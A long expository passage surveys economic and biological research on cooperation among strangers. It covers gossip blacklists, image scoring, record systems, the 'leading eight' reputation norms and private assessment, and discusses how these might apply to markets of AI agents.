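These conversations have to carry a lot of information. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove in their 2020 draft of the same paper that when pairs seldom meet, talk can restore cooperation only if the number of possible messages grows exponentially with N, which means that message length must grow in proportion to the population. One bit for each of a million agents is 125 kilobytes. People could not convey that much each time they met someone new, but software can send it in a fraction of a second. For a billion agents, it would be 125 megabytes per meeting, which is a lot of data to exchange before a ten-cent purchase.

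Agents can also talk more often than they trade. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that their results still hold when the two happen at different rates, if trades are frequent and news travels quickly relative to how far ahead agents look. If each agent traded once an hour but swapped lists with a random agent every second, news of a cheater would reach nearly all of a million agents within about half a minute, so most would know before the cheater's next trade.

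The blacklist scheme is only an approximate equilibrium, meaning that agents might gain slightly by departing from it. In the unlikely event that nearly every agent is a committed defector, an agent that has learned of only one other cooperator has no reason to cooperate with it, since the two will hardly ever meet again. Once agents worry that others may have reached this conclusion, cooperation can break down even when there are many cooperators.

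Sugaya and Wolitzky fix this with a much more complicated scheme, in which agents cooperate only after learning that enough others are willing to. Agents attach to each piece of news the names of everyone who passed it on, and they believe a report about an agent only if that agent did not help pass it on. An agent's payoff doesn't depend on whether the agent it reports on is punished, so it has no reason to lie. Sugaya and Wolitzky warn against reading the scheme as a description of how people behave. Software could follow it more easily than people could, especially if agents signed their messages.

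The proof that cooperation fails without talk assumes that agents' types are independent, but sharing a model can make them correlated. In the extreme case, all agents run on one model and either all or none of them are committed defectors. If none are, contagion can work as before. If agents also have individual faults, the argument for failure should still apply, because those faults are independent given the model's quality. The proofs that gossip works already allow for correlated types.

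A more serious weakness is that the model assumes committed defectors refuse to cooperate but don't try to wreck the system by spreading lies. It also assumes that ordinary agents don't compete with one another, so none of them profits from a rival's exclusion. In a real market, a seller might well want its competitors on the blacklist. Under the simple scheme, a false entry would spread as fast as a true one, and agents would then cheat an innocent partner.

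Agents exchange such long lists because they do not know whom they will meet next. Sugaya and Wolitzky's impossibility result does not cover signals about an agent's current partner. If each agent learns its partner's standing before acting, cooperation is possible even in an infinite population, and that standing can be a single bit.

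## Is it enough to know what a partner did before?

One simple way to judge an agent's standing is to count how often it has helped others. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, built a model on such a count, which they call an image score. Players meet in random pairs and play the donation game, with cost c and benefit b. Every player starts with a score of 0. A donor gains a point by helping and loses one by refusing, whoever the recipient is. Each player's strategy is to help anyone whose score is at least some threshold k. With k = 0, a player helps newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as it has refused. Players with a very low k help everyone, and those with a very high k help no one.

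In one simulation, Nowak and Sigmund started 100 players with random thresholds k and set b = 1 and c = 0.1. They drew 125 pairs per generation, so each player had only 2.5 interactions on average and almost never met the same partner twice. Players then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 166 generations, every player had k = 0.

When Nowak and Sigmund added occasional mutations, cooperation came and went in cycles. Once discriminating players (those with k near 0) had driven out the defectors, players that helped everyone did just as well and could spread by chance. Defectors then exploited these helpers and took over, until discriminating players returned.

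Cooperation also depended on the share of players who learned of each act. When about ten random onlookers saw each act, players with cooperative thresholds made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

### How much agents need to know

Nowak and Sigmund derived an exact condition from a simpler version of the model. In this version, a player's score is good if it helped the last time it was a donor, and bad if it refused. Some players always defect. The others, called discriminators, help everyone except recipients they know have a bad score. A discriminator knows a given recipient's score with probability q.

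Take b = 5 and c = 1, and suppose everyone else is a discriminator. A donor that helps pays 1 and has a good score until its next turn as donor. Before then it will be a recipient once on average, if it lives long enough. With a bad score it would miss out on 5 whenever the donor knew its score, an expected loss of 5q. Helping therefore pays if 5q is more than 1, so q must exceed 0.2. In general, the condition is

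q > c/b.

Players must also live long enough for a good score to be useful. Nowak and Sigmund showed that the average number of rounds in a lifetime must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). In the example, this minimum is 1.5 rounds if q = 1, 2.3 if q = 0.5 and 9 if q = 0.25. Discriminators must also be common enough at the start. With q = 0.5 and long lives, defectors win if fewer than about 40% of players are discriminators.

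Population size affects these conditions only through q. Onlookers and gossip reach a smaller share of a larger population, but a log that any agent can search could keep q close to 1 among millions of agents.

### Why refusing a cheater does not pay

Nowak and Sigmund noted that a discriminator lowers its own score when it refuses to help a low scorer. In the example with q = 1, a donor that refuses a known defector saves 1 but loses 5 on average. The donor faces the same choice when the recipient has a good score, because its own future does not depend on whom it helped. It therefore does best to help everyone, including defectors, if q is above 0.2, and to help no one if q is below 0.2.

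A donor is willing to help some recipients and refuse others only when q is exactly 0.2, where it is indifferent between helping and refusing. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, object that image scoring in general never gives an agent a strict incentive to discriminate. They cite Leimar and Hammerstein (2001) and Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) for the related finding that cooperation based on image scoring is unstable in several settings.

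Justified refusals also spread bad scores, because a donor that refuses an agent with a bad score gets one itself. Suppose that all agents discriminate anyway, and that a share ε of attempts to help fail by accident. In the simpler model, the share of agents with a bad score then settles at ε/(1 − q + εq). With 1% accidents, this is 2% if q = 0.5 and 9% if q = 0.9. If q = 1, everyone eventually has a bad score and nobody helps. Better information makes the damage from accidents worse because only donors that don't know about a recipient's bad score will try to help it and so avoid getting a bad score for refusing.

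People seem to take scores into account. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment in which Wedekind and Milinski put 80 Swiss students into groups of ten. Donors could pay 2 francs to give another student 4, and could see all of that student's earlier choices as a donor. The review treats as confirmed the prediction that those who help will receive help. In 2001, Milinski and colleagues tested whether people excuse justified refusals, as they would under a standing norm, and found that participants' choices fitted image scoring better than standing. So people may punish low scorers even though doing so damages their own reputation, which an AI agent that pursues only its own payoff would have no reason to do.

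### Any record of an agent's own actions

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, examine whether a longer or more detailed record solves the problem. In their model, an effectively infinite population plays the prisoner's dilemma. After each round, an agent stays with probability δ, and newcomers with blank records replace those that leave. Agents meet at random, and each sees only its partner's record. A record system consists of the possible records and a rule for updating them, possibly with errors. Clark and colleagues study steady states, in which the share of agents with each record stays constant.

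A first-order record depends only on the agent's own past actions. Examples include an image score and a complete log of an agent's actions that leaves out what its partners did. Clark and colleagues also count eBay's ratings as first-order, because users have no information about how their partner's past partners behaved.

They look for strict equilibria, in which every agent strictly prefers the action its strategy prescribes. Small changes in payoffs do not reverse a strict preference, but they can make an indifferent agent prefer either action.

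Let Δ be the future payoff that an agent loses by defecting now, discounted to the present. With first-order records, Δ can depend on the agent's own record but not on its current partner. If the partner is going to cooperate, defecting gains g immediately, so the agent strictly prefers to cooperate only if

Δ > g.

If the partner is going to defect, cooperating loses l immediately, so the agent strictly prefers to defect only if

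Δ < l.

Cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors requires both inequalities to hold, which is possible only if g is less than l.

Suppose instead that g is at least l. Agents also cannot defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors, because two agents with the same record would have to act alike when they met, and both would want to switch. Each agent must therefore cooperate with everyone or defect against everyone. But then an agent's record does not affect how others treat it, so defecting does not hurt it later. In a strict equilibrium, all agents therefore always defect, however long they live and however detailed their records are.

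This result applies to the donation game, where g and l both equal c/(b − c). With b = 5 and c = 1, Δ would have to be both above and below 0.25. A second-order record avoids this conflict because it also shows what the agent's partner did, so an agent need not lose anything by defecting against a defector.

As Wolitzky explains, Takahashi reached the same conclusion in 2010 for a fixed population, but also found a way to sustain cooperation when g is at least l. In Takahashi's equilibria, agents are always exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so they are willing to base their choice on their partner's record.

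Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, showed that such equilibria break down once a small share of agents follow fixed strategies regardless of payoff. In their model, each agent sees a random sample of its partner's past actions. When some agents follow fixed strategies, an agent that has often defected is more likely to defect again. When g exceeds l, an agent gains more by defecting against a partner that is likely to cooperate. Partners therefore cooperate more with an agent that looks like a defector than with one that looks cooperative, and an agent that always defects does better than one that sometimes cooperates. Universal defection is then the only equilibrium that survives, however many past actions agents see. This result assumes that agents act only on what they see of their partner. If they can also use the date or their own history, Heller and Mohlin show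 only that full cooperation is impossible.

### When being cheated costs more than cheating gains

First-order records can work if g is less than l. This might be true of two agents that exchange sensitive data, if a leak hurts the victim more than it benefits the cheater. When g is less than l, agents in Heller and Mohlin's model can sustain cooperation if they see at least two of a partner's past actions. They cooperate if they see no defections, defect if they see two or more, and defect with some probability if they see one.

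Clark and colleagues (2020) studied a simpler rule that counts each agent's recorded defections. An agent is in good standing until its count reaches a limit K, and then it is permanently in bad standing. Two agents in good standing cooperate, and any other pair defects. Errors raise everyone's count over time, so if K is too low, most long-lived agents end up in bad standing. If K is too high, newcomers can cheat several times without consequences.

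Let μ be the share of agents in good standing, and suppose agents live long and errors are rare. An agent that is one defection away from the limit must still be willing to defect against a partner in bad standing. If it cooperated instead, it would lose l but keep its good standing until it next met such a partner. Before then it would meet μ/(1 − μ) partners in good standing on average, and earn 1 from each. So l must be greater than μ/(1 − μ), which means μ must be less than l/(1 + l).

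Newcomers must also prefer not to cheat a partner in good standing. A newcomer earns μ per round at first, but its lifetime average is only μ², because only pairs in good standing cooperate. The difference, μ(1 − μ), limits how much its defections can cost it. It has to defect in a share 1 − μ of rounds, whenever it meets a partner in bad standing, so each defection can cost it at most μ. The threat of losing this amount deters cheating only if g is less than μ. The two conditions together are

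g < μ < l/(1 + l).

With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, between 50% and 71% of agents can be in good standing. Even at 71%, the average payoff is only about half that of full cooperation. If g is greater than l/(1 + l), the rule cannot sustain any cooperation in this limit.

More complicated strategies can do better. Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that nearly all agents can cooperate when g is less than both 1 and l. They used Ellison's threads to make the future count for less, so that agents near the limit don't have too strong an incentive to protect their records.

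If g is 1 or more and records contain errors, cooperation fails completely unless l exceeds g + g². With g = 1.5, l must be more than 3.75. This result depends on the same restriction on mutual defection as Fudenberg and Wolitzky's results for noisy jobs. When l is high enough, agents close to the limit cooperate even with defectors, to avoid another mark on their records. Defectors profit from this, but fewer agents fall into bad standing, so everyone meets more cooperators.

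### Walking away

So far, agents have punished cheaters by defecting, and nobody can tell from a first-order record whether a defection was a punishment or a fraud. Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that this problem disappears if either partner can walk away from a deal, which gives both a payoff e between 0 and 1. Agents cooperate with partners in good standing and walk away from all others, and an agent loses its good standing only by defecting.

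The record does not have to penalise walking away, because nobody wants to walk away from a cooperator and get e instead of 1. Without errors, a cheater gains g once and then gets e instead of 1 in every later round, so the threat deters cheating if

g ≤ δ(1 − e)/(1 − δ).

For g = 1, δ must be at least 0.67 if e = 0.5, and at least 0.91 if e = 0.9. The size of l no longer matters. Agents with better alternatives to dealing need more patience because exclusion hurts them less.

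This works only if agents lose something by walking away from a good partner. In the donation game they lose nothing, because a donor saves c whether it walks away or refuses to give. But a seller that turns down an honest buyer loses its profit on the sale. A market for AI agents could therefore use simple records, provided they distinguish orders a seller declined from orders it accepted and then faked.

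Choosing partners can also help where agents give without payment. In *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, Roberts (2015) let players donate to anyone in their group or to no one. Image scoring produced cycles of cooperation and defection under random pairing, but cooperation was almost complete with partner choice.

Purchases such as the code check are easier still, because only the seller can cheat. Clark and colleagues show that buyers can trust sellers who have fewer failures than some limit. Buyers do not need records of their own, since it is already in their interest to avoid a seller they expect to cheat.

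### How long records should last

A buyer has reason to avoid past cheaters only as long as it expects them to cheat again. *Community Enforcement of Trust* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2018) shows that this can make detailed records self-defeating if old entries expire. In the paper's main example, a lender decides whether to make a loan, and the borrower then decides whether to repay. Each pair meets only once, and a few borrowers default because they cannot pay. Lenders can see whether a borrower defaulted in each of the last K rounds, but nothing earlier.

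Suppose a borrower gains 1 from a loan if it repays and 3 if it defaults, and δ is 0.9. Lenders are supposed to refuse anyone who has defaulted in the last three rounds. A borrower with a clean record would then gain an extra 2 now by defaulting but lose 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.44 in later loans, so it repays.

Suppose a lender considers breaking the rule by lending to a recent defaulter. If the borrower defaults again, its three rounds of exclusion start over. The older its last default, the more rounds of exclusion this adds.

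| Rounds since the last default | Cost of defaulting again | What the borrower would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | Default |
| 2 | 1.54 | Default |
| 3 | 2.44 | Repay |

After three rounds, the old default is about to disappear from the record, so the borrower has as much to lose as one with a clean record. Lenders can see this, so they lend to that borrower. Defaulters are then excluded for only two rounds and lose 1.71, less than the 2 they gain by defaulting. Borrowers with clean records start to default as well, and lending stops. Longer records do not help, because the same reasoning shortens ten rounds of exclusion to nine, then to eight, and so on until exclusion no longer deters anyone.

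Lending can survive if lenders see less. Suppose they see only a flag showing whether the borrower has defaulted in the last three rounds. If flagged borrowers are spread evenly over the three rounds, two thirds of them would default again. A lender that gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 1 on a default would lose an average of 1/3 per loan to flagged borrowers, so it refuses them. Borrowers with clean records again face the full three rounds of exclusion if they default, so they repay.

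If loans are very profitable, lenders may be tempted to lend even to flagged borrowers. Bhaskar and Thomas show that lending can continue if exclusion lasts longer or flagged borrowers sometimes get loans. Their proof that detailed records fail covers only equilibria that survive small random changes in payoffs, which excludes equilibria that rely on exact indifference, as Takahashi's do.

Records often expire in practice. Bhaskar and Thomas note that American credit records drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, and that Amazon summarises a seller's performance over the last twelve months. Software agents could keep records forever, which would prevent this kind of unravelling, but permanent records can also destroy a market. In *Memory and Markets*, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo studied sellers whose quality changes at random over time, as an AI agent's might when its developer updates the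 model. When average quality is low, trade always breaks down if records are kept forever, but deleting old entries in the right way can sustain it. In their model, buyers and sellers do best overall when good reports expire quickly and bad reports last much longer, but not forever.

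## How can a community tell a justified refusal from cheating?

A first-order record omits whom an agent was dealing with, so it cannot distinguish a cheater from an agent that refused to help a cheater. The economist Robert Sugden proposed a rule in 1986 that takes this into account. Marietta Leina, whose doctoral thesis compares it experimentally with image scoring, calls it Good Standing. *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* (Podder, Righi and Takács, 2021) explains that an agent loses its good standing if it fails to help another agent in good standing, and regains it by helping one. An agent does not lose its good standing by refusing to help an agent in bad standing.

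Kandori's labels, which might be reputations, memberships or licences, can also distinguish justified refusal from cheating. An agent's new label can depend on what both partners did and on the labels they had when they met. A guild could therefore expel a member who cheats another member, but keep one who refuses to serve somebody it has already expelled.

### Four ways to judge a donor

Suppose that agents play the donation game, each has either a good or a bad reputation, and everyone sees the same reputations. After each round, the donor gets a new reputation. The table compares four rules for assigning it. Image scoring appears in its simpler version, where only the donor's latest action counts.

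| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

Simple standing, stern judging and shunning differ only in how they treat a donor that meets a recipient with a bad reputation. Under simple standing, the donor gets a good reputation whether it helps or refuses. Under stern judging, it gets a good reputation only if it refuses, and under shunning it gets a bad one either way.

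Suppose everyone starts with a good reputation and one agent refuses to help a good recipient. All four rules give the defector a bad reputation. In the next three rounds, the defector is the recipient, each time with a different donor. The first two donors refuse to help it. The third helps, perhaps because it did not check the defector's reputation.

| | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
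|---|---|---|---|---|
| First partner, which refuses | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Second partner, which refuses | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Third partner, which helps | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Agents with a bad reputation, including the defector | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Shunning spreads bad reputations just as image scoring does. Suppose everyone helps good recipients and refuses bad ones. Under either rule, a donor then ends the round with a good reputation only if its recipient had a good reputation and the help arrived. If 1% of attempts to help fail, the share of agents with a good reputation falls by 1% each time everyone has had a turn as donor, and halves after 69 turns each.

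Under simple standing and stern judging, a donor gets a bad reputation only if it meets a good recipient and its help fails. The share x of agents with a bad reputation then settles at just under 1%, the solution to x = 0.01(1 − x).

These two rules also give agents a reason to discriminate. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) showed in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* that a good reputation is worth b under both rules, as it is under image scoring when everyone knows the scores.

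With b = 5 and c = 1, a donor that helps a good recipient gives up 1 to keep a reputation worth 5. If the recipient is bad, the donor saves 1 by refusing and loses nothing later. Under stern judging, the donor would lose 6 by helping a bad recipient, 1 from the help itself and 5 from losing its good reputation. Donors therefore strictly prefer to help the good and refuse the bad, and no first-order record can produce that strict preference in this game.

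Errors make a good reputation less reliable as a reward. Let α be the chance that a donor gets the opposite reputation to the one it should, e the chance that intended help fails, and m the chance that observers mistake a refusal for help. Glynatsi and colleagues showed that both rules are stable if

b/c > 1/[(1 − 2α)(1 − e)(1 − m)].

The benefit must exceed the cost by about 4% if all three error rates are 1%, and by 54% if they are all 10%. This threshold is the same for stern judging and simple standing, but agents that depart from the prescribed behavior lose more on average under stern judging. That may explain why stern judging often did better in earlier evolutionary simulations.

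### The leading eight

Biologists have searched systematically for other rules that work. In their models, a social norm consists of an assessment rule, which assigns reputations, and an action rule, which prescribes when to help. *How should we define goodness?* (Ohtsuki and Iwasa, 2004) examines all 4,096 norms that have two possible reputations and are based on the donor's action and the current reputations of donor and recipient.

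This is the number of ways to pair an assessment rule with an action rule. An assessment rule gives the donor a good or bad reputation in each of eight cases, because the donor is already good or bad, the recipient is good or bad, and the donor helps or refuses. That makes 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. An action rule sets whether the donor helps for each of the four combinations of reputations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 action rules and 256 × 16 = 4,096 pairs.

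Ohtsuki and Iwasa looked for norms that are evolutionarily stable, meaning that if almost everyone follows the norm, a rare agent that behaves differently earns less. They also required a high level of cooperation despite occasional errors in helping and in reporting what donors did. Only eight norms, now known as the leading eight, met both requirements. They can sustain cooperation even when the benefit of help is only slightly greater than its cost.

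The leading eight agree on five of the eight assessments. In *The leading eight*, Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006) described all eight as nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving. Later papers usually list four conditions.

For cooperation to last, a good donor that helps a good recipient must keep its good reputation. When errors are rare, almost all meetings are between two good agents, so if this help led to a bad reputation, hardly anyone would keep a good one.

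The norm must also give a bad reputation to any donor that refuses a good recipient, even if the donor's reputation is already bad. Otherwise a bad donor could regain a good reputation without helping anyone. Glynatsi and colleagues describe another sixteen norms that allow this, but they are stable only if b is more than 2c. Under those norms a bad reputation does less harm, because its owner misses out on b as a recipient but saves c on its next turn as donor. The net loss, b − c, has to be greater than the c that a cheater saves.

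Another condition is justified punishment, under which a good donor who refuses a bad recipient remains good. Image scoring and shunning do not meet this condition. Murase, Kim and Baek (2022) note in *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations* that a norm without it works essentially like image scoring. Glynatsi and colleagues consider human behavior largely consistent with the leading eight, but describe the evidence on whether people judge refusals this way as mixed.

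Finally, a donor with a bad reputation must be able to regain a good one, which it does by helping a good recipient. This apology costs c and, under most of the eight norms, restores a reputation worth at least b, so the agent has a reason to make it. If reputations could not be regained, an agent whose help failed 1% of the time would have an even chance of permanently losing its good reputation within 69 attempts to help good recipients. Cheating remains unprofitable despite forgiveness, because a cheater saves c but can expect to lose more than c before it recovers its reputation.

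The three remaining assessments are of a good donor that helps a bad recipient, a bad donor that helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor that refuses a bad recipient. Each assessment can be good or bad, which gives 2³ = 8 norms. The table gives the donor's new reputation in each case, using the names that Glynatsi and colleagues list. Two of the norms have no common name.

| Norm | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | Prescribed action when both are bad |
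|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Good | Good | Bad | Help |
| Consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad | Help |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | Good | Refuse |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | Refuse |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | Refuse |
| Stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good | Refuse |
| Staying | Good | Bad | Bad | Refuse |
| Judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | Refuse |

The last column follows from the two before it. A bad donor should help a bad recipient only if helping would make the donor good and refusing would leave it bad.

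Murase and colleagues explain that these assessments hardly affect a population that already cooperates, because the cases they cover are rare. If 1% of agents are bad, two bad agents meet in only one round in 10,000. A good donor has no reason to help a bad recipient, so that case is rare too.

The choice matters more when many agents always refuse to help. Under simple standing, L4, L5 and stern judging, such an agent regains a good reputation whenever it refuses a bad recipient. Suppose 10% of agents always refuse, the rest follow the norm and nobody makes errors. The share of all agents with a bad reputation, x, is then 0.1(1 − x), or 9.1%, and the agents that always refuse have a good reputation 9.1% of the time. If half the population always refuses, these agents have a good reputation a third of the time.

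Defectors can then benefit from good reputations they don't deserve. Let n be the share of agents that follow the norm. Over one turn in each role, a follower earns (1 − x)(nb − c) more than a defector, so it does better only if n is greater than c/b. With b = 2 and c = 1, followers must make up more than half the population. Under the other four norms, a defector stays bad once it has refused a good recipient. It then earns nothing, while followers earn n(b − c), so followers do better whatever their share of the population.

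Podder and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with b = 2 and c = 1, where agents learned about a partner by asking that partner's neighbors in a network. In one version, simple standing, L4, L5 and stern judging failed when each neighbor had less than a 25% chance of having witnessed the partner's behavior, and produced almost full cooperation when the chance was above 40%. The other four norms worked with less information. Staying and judging were the most robust when agents also copied successful neighbors rather than the most successful strategy in the whole population. For a market where many agents may be faulty, these results favor a rule that does not restore a bad agent's reputation merely because it refused another bad agent.

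Real ratings often have more than two levels. Murase and colleagues checked about 33 billion norms with three reputation levels and found 2,067,861 that sustained cooperation at every benefit-to-cost ratio they tested, from 1.1 to 10. Under all of these norms, as under the leading eight, agents punish defectors and defectors can regain a good reputation. But some of the norms lower the reputation of an agent that punishes, and some restore a defector's reputation only in stages. A community therefore has many workable rating systems to choose from, though they are a tiny share of the possible designs.

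### What "second-order" means

Biologists and economists both call some of these rules "second-order", but they classify them differently. In the donation game that biologists study, the recipient does nothing, so the extra information a second-order rule uses concerns the recipient's reputation. Economists usually study games in which both partners act, so the extra information can be what the partner did.

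| Information used to update an agent's record, besides its own action | Economics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| None | First-order | First-order |
| What the partner did | Second-order | No separate term |
| The partner's reputation | Interdependent | Second-order |
| The agent's own current reputation | Allowed in every type | Third-order |

Biologists thus call simple standing and stern judging second-order norms, but both require what economists call interdependent records. Wolitzky adds that different authors have called an agent's record its status, state or standing.

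### Inferring a past partner's standing

Interdependent records are hard to use in practice because the community can't decide whether an agent was right to refuse a partner without knowing the partner's standing at the time. That standing depended on the standing of the partner's own earlier partners, and so on. A registry can avoid tracing this chain by updating everyone's standing after each deal, but one wrong entry may then cause others. In 2020, Clark and colleagues objected that models of social standing are "not informationally robust".

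When both partners act, however, the community can often infer a partner's standing from its action. If a log shows that an agent and its partner both defected, the agent was probably punishing a partner in bad standing or being punished itself. If the agent defected while its partner cooperated, the agent was cheating. Economists have used this observation to prove a folk theorem for second-order records.

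Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite had already proved a folk theorem in 1995 for records that also take the partner's status into account. Clark and colleagues showed in 2021 that the partner's status is unnecessary. In the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest version of the construction works as follows:

1. Every agent starts in good standing.
2. Two agents in good standing cooperate with each other. In any other pair, both defect.
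3. An agent stays in good standing as long as each of its past rounds ended in mutual cooperation or mutual defection.
4. After any other result, it is in bad standing permanently.

Two agents in good standing have the same incentive to cooperate as a fixed pair that meets every round, so they cooperate if g ≤ δ/(1 − δ). Agents in bad standing always defect because they cannot improve their records. An agent in good standing that meets one of them does best to defect too, since this avoids a loss of l and leaves its own standing intact.

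The condition does not depend on population size, and l can be larger or smaller than g. The theorem also covers other games. Patient agents can sustain any action that, when everyone takes it, gives each agent more than the lowest payoff a partner could force on them.

Under these rules a victim also ends up in bad standing, because its record shows that it cooperated while its partner defected. This is harmless in the error-free equilibrium, where nobody cheats, but it would be a serious flaw in a real market. In the prisoner's dilemma, the community could spare victims by penalising only agents that defect against a cooperator. This would not change incentives, because an agent facing a defector already prefers to defect.

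Sabotage is harder to prevent. An agent in bad standing can cooperate with a good partner that is defecting to punish it. The partner's record then looks like a cheater's, and the partner loses its good standing. The saboteur loses l each time, so an agent that cares only about its payoff in the game would not do this, but an attacker might accept the loss to damage a competitor. A registry that also recorded the standing of both partners could show that the punishment was justified.

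The shortcut also fails in the donation game, because the recipient takes no action that could reveal its standing. The community therefore needs to know the recipient's reputation directly.

### How the scheme survives errors

If bad standing were permanent, errors would gradually push most long-lived agents into it, so Clark and colleagues let agents return to good standing after M rounds of mutual defection. An agent in bad standing is willing to defect in these rounds because defecting is its best response to a partner that defects and also brings its return closer.

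M must be high enough to deter cheating but low enough to keep most agents in good standing. Suppose g = 1, M = 2 and errors put an agent in bad standing once in every 100 rounds that it spends in good standing. The agent then spends about two rounds in every 102 in bad standing, so about 98% of agents are in good standing and about 96% of pairs cooperate. A δ of about 0.65 is enough to deter cheating. If g is 5, agents need to be more patient and M must be at least 6. With M = 6, about 94% of agents are in good standing and 89% of pairs cooperate.

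Clark and colleagues proved that the share of agents that cooperate can approach 100% for any g and l as lifespans grow and errors become rare. The equilibria that achieve this are also strict, whereas with first-order records no strict equilibrium supports cooperation when g is at least l.

### What a community needs

Agents must first agree on a norm. Suppose half of them use simple standing and half use stern judging, and an agent helps a recipient with a bad reputation. The half using simple standing will think the helper good, the half using stern judging will think it bad, and the two halves will then disagree about any donor that refuses to help that agent. Ohtsuki and Iwasa's search avoids such disagreements by assuming that all agents hold the same opinions. As *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023) points out, opinions are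 naturally shared if a central authority makes all the assessments.

A newcomer also has to find out which norm the others use. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, placed a single learning agent in populations that followed versions of simple standing or stern judging. Several standard reinforcement learning methods, which learn by trial and error, did not learn to treat partners differently according to their reputation. The agent's actions affected its rewards only later and through other agents' opinions, so these methods could not identify which actions had led to rewards. Their own method models how the other agents respond to reputations and calculates how each action affects the agent's rewards through those responses. It earned 99% of the reward that full cooperation would have produced. The results suggest that an agent may need an explicit description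 of the norm, or a method designed to infer it, before a reputation system can influence its behavior.

The record must also reach the next partner before that partner acts. If donors learn a recipient's reputation only with probability q and help when they don't know it, helping a good recipient benefits the donor only if q is greater than c/b, the same condition as under image scoring. A donor that unknowingly helps a bad recipient loses its good reputation under stern judging but not under simple standing.

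The folk theorem requires a record that shows what both sides did. Clark and colleagues give the example of Airbnb, where users can look up the feedback a partner left about others. A market for AI agents could log both sides' actions automatically, at least where software can check whether each side did its part.

Each record must also stay attached to the agent that earned it. Newcomers start in good standing under the folk theorem's rules, so a cheater that can freely return under a new name avoids the M rounds of punishment.

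## What if agents disagree about who is good?

The leading eight norms work when all agents hold the same opinion of each agent. If nobody publishes reputations, each agent has to keep its own list of who is good, which biologists call private assessment. A million agents would then hold about a trillion opinions of one another. Two agents' lists can differ because they saw different deals, or because one of them misread what it saw.

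### How one mistake spreads

Suppose everyone uses stern judging, sees every deal and starts with a good opinion of everyone else. Agent B helps somebody, but A misreads this as a refusal and lists B as bad. A then refuses to help B the next time they meet. Everyone else thinks B is good, so they all list A as bad. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) illustrates the same chain of events with three agents.

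A's mistake also leads A to misjudge other agents. If C helps B, everyone else approves, but A sees C helping a bad recipient and lists C as bad. If D then helps C, A lists D as bad too. A single mistake often disappears, because A judges B again the next time B acts. But under stern judging, agents don't tend to correct mistakes faster than they spread them.

To see why, consider two agents watching the same donor. If they agree about the recipient, they will agree about the donor, whether it helps or refuses. If they disagree about the recipient, they will disagree about the donor. Only an error can change this. Let d be the chance that two agents disagree about a third, and η the chance that exactly one of them misjudges a given act. Once every agent has acted as donor again,

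new d = d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η.

For any η between 0 and 1, d stops changing only when it reaches one half. If each observer errs 1% of the time, η is about 2%. Two agents who start in full agreement will disagree about roughly a quarter of the population once every agent has been the donor 17 times, and about 43% of it after 50 times. A lower error rate slows the rise toward one half but doesn't prevent it.

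Uchida and Sasaki showed in 2013 that under these conditions half the population ends up seeing each agent as good, whatever it does. Kessinger and Plotkin explain in *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024) that defectors then do better than agents that follow the norm, because both receive help half the time but only the followers give anything up to help others. With b = 5 and c = 1, a defector averages 2.5 and a follower 2. Raising b doesn't change this difference, because both gain equally from it.

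*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) traced the problem to how strongly agents' opinions are correlated. It proved that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable if opinions are statistically independent, as they are when only one randomly chosen agent sees each act. In that case, a donor can't use its own opinion of a recipient to predict the observer's, so its best choice is the same for every recipient, as it is under image scoring. The proof covers only populations with at most two strategies, so a mixture of more than two might still be stable.

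### The leading eight with private opinions

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested the leading eight norms without assuming that agents share opinions. Most of the norms were no longer stable once agents sometimes misread what others did. Even when one of them evolved, frequent errors could reduce cooperation considerably.

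Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues reran this model in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, with 50 agents, b = 5 and c = 1. Each agent had a 90% chance of seeing any given act and misread 5% of the acts it saw. Agents could follow one of the eight norms, always help or always refuse, and they tended to copy others with higher payoffs.

Only consistent standing did well. Its followers made up 89% of the population on average. Simple standing, L4, L5 and stern judging hardly evolved. Under judging, followers eventually thought everyone was bad, and there was no cooperation. In a separate test with fixed numbers of followers, helpers and defectors, standing and staying were the only norms under which more than 80% of followers' opinions of one another stayed good.

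Later work has not found a way to make the strictest norms work when agents disagree. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) starts from the finding that judging and stern judging fail in this case. Glynatsi and colleagues published exact stability conditions the same year, but these apply only to public reputations.

### Norms that limit disagreement

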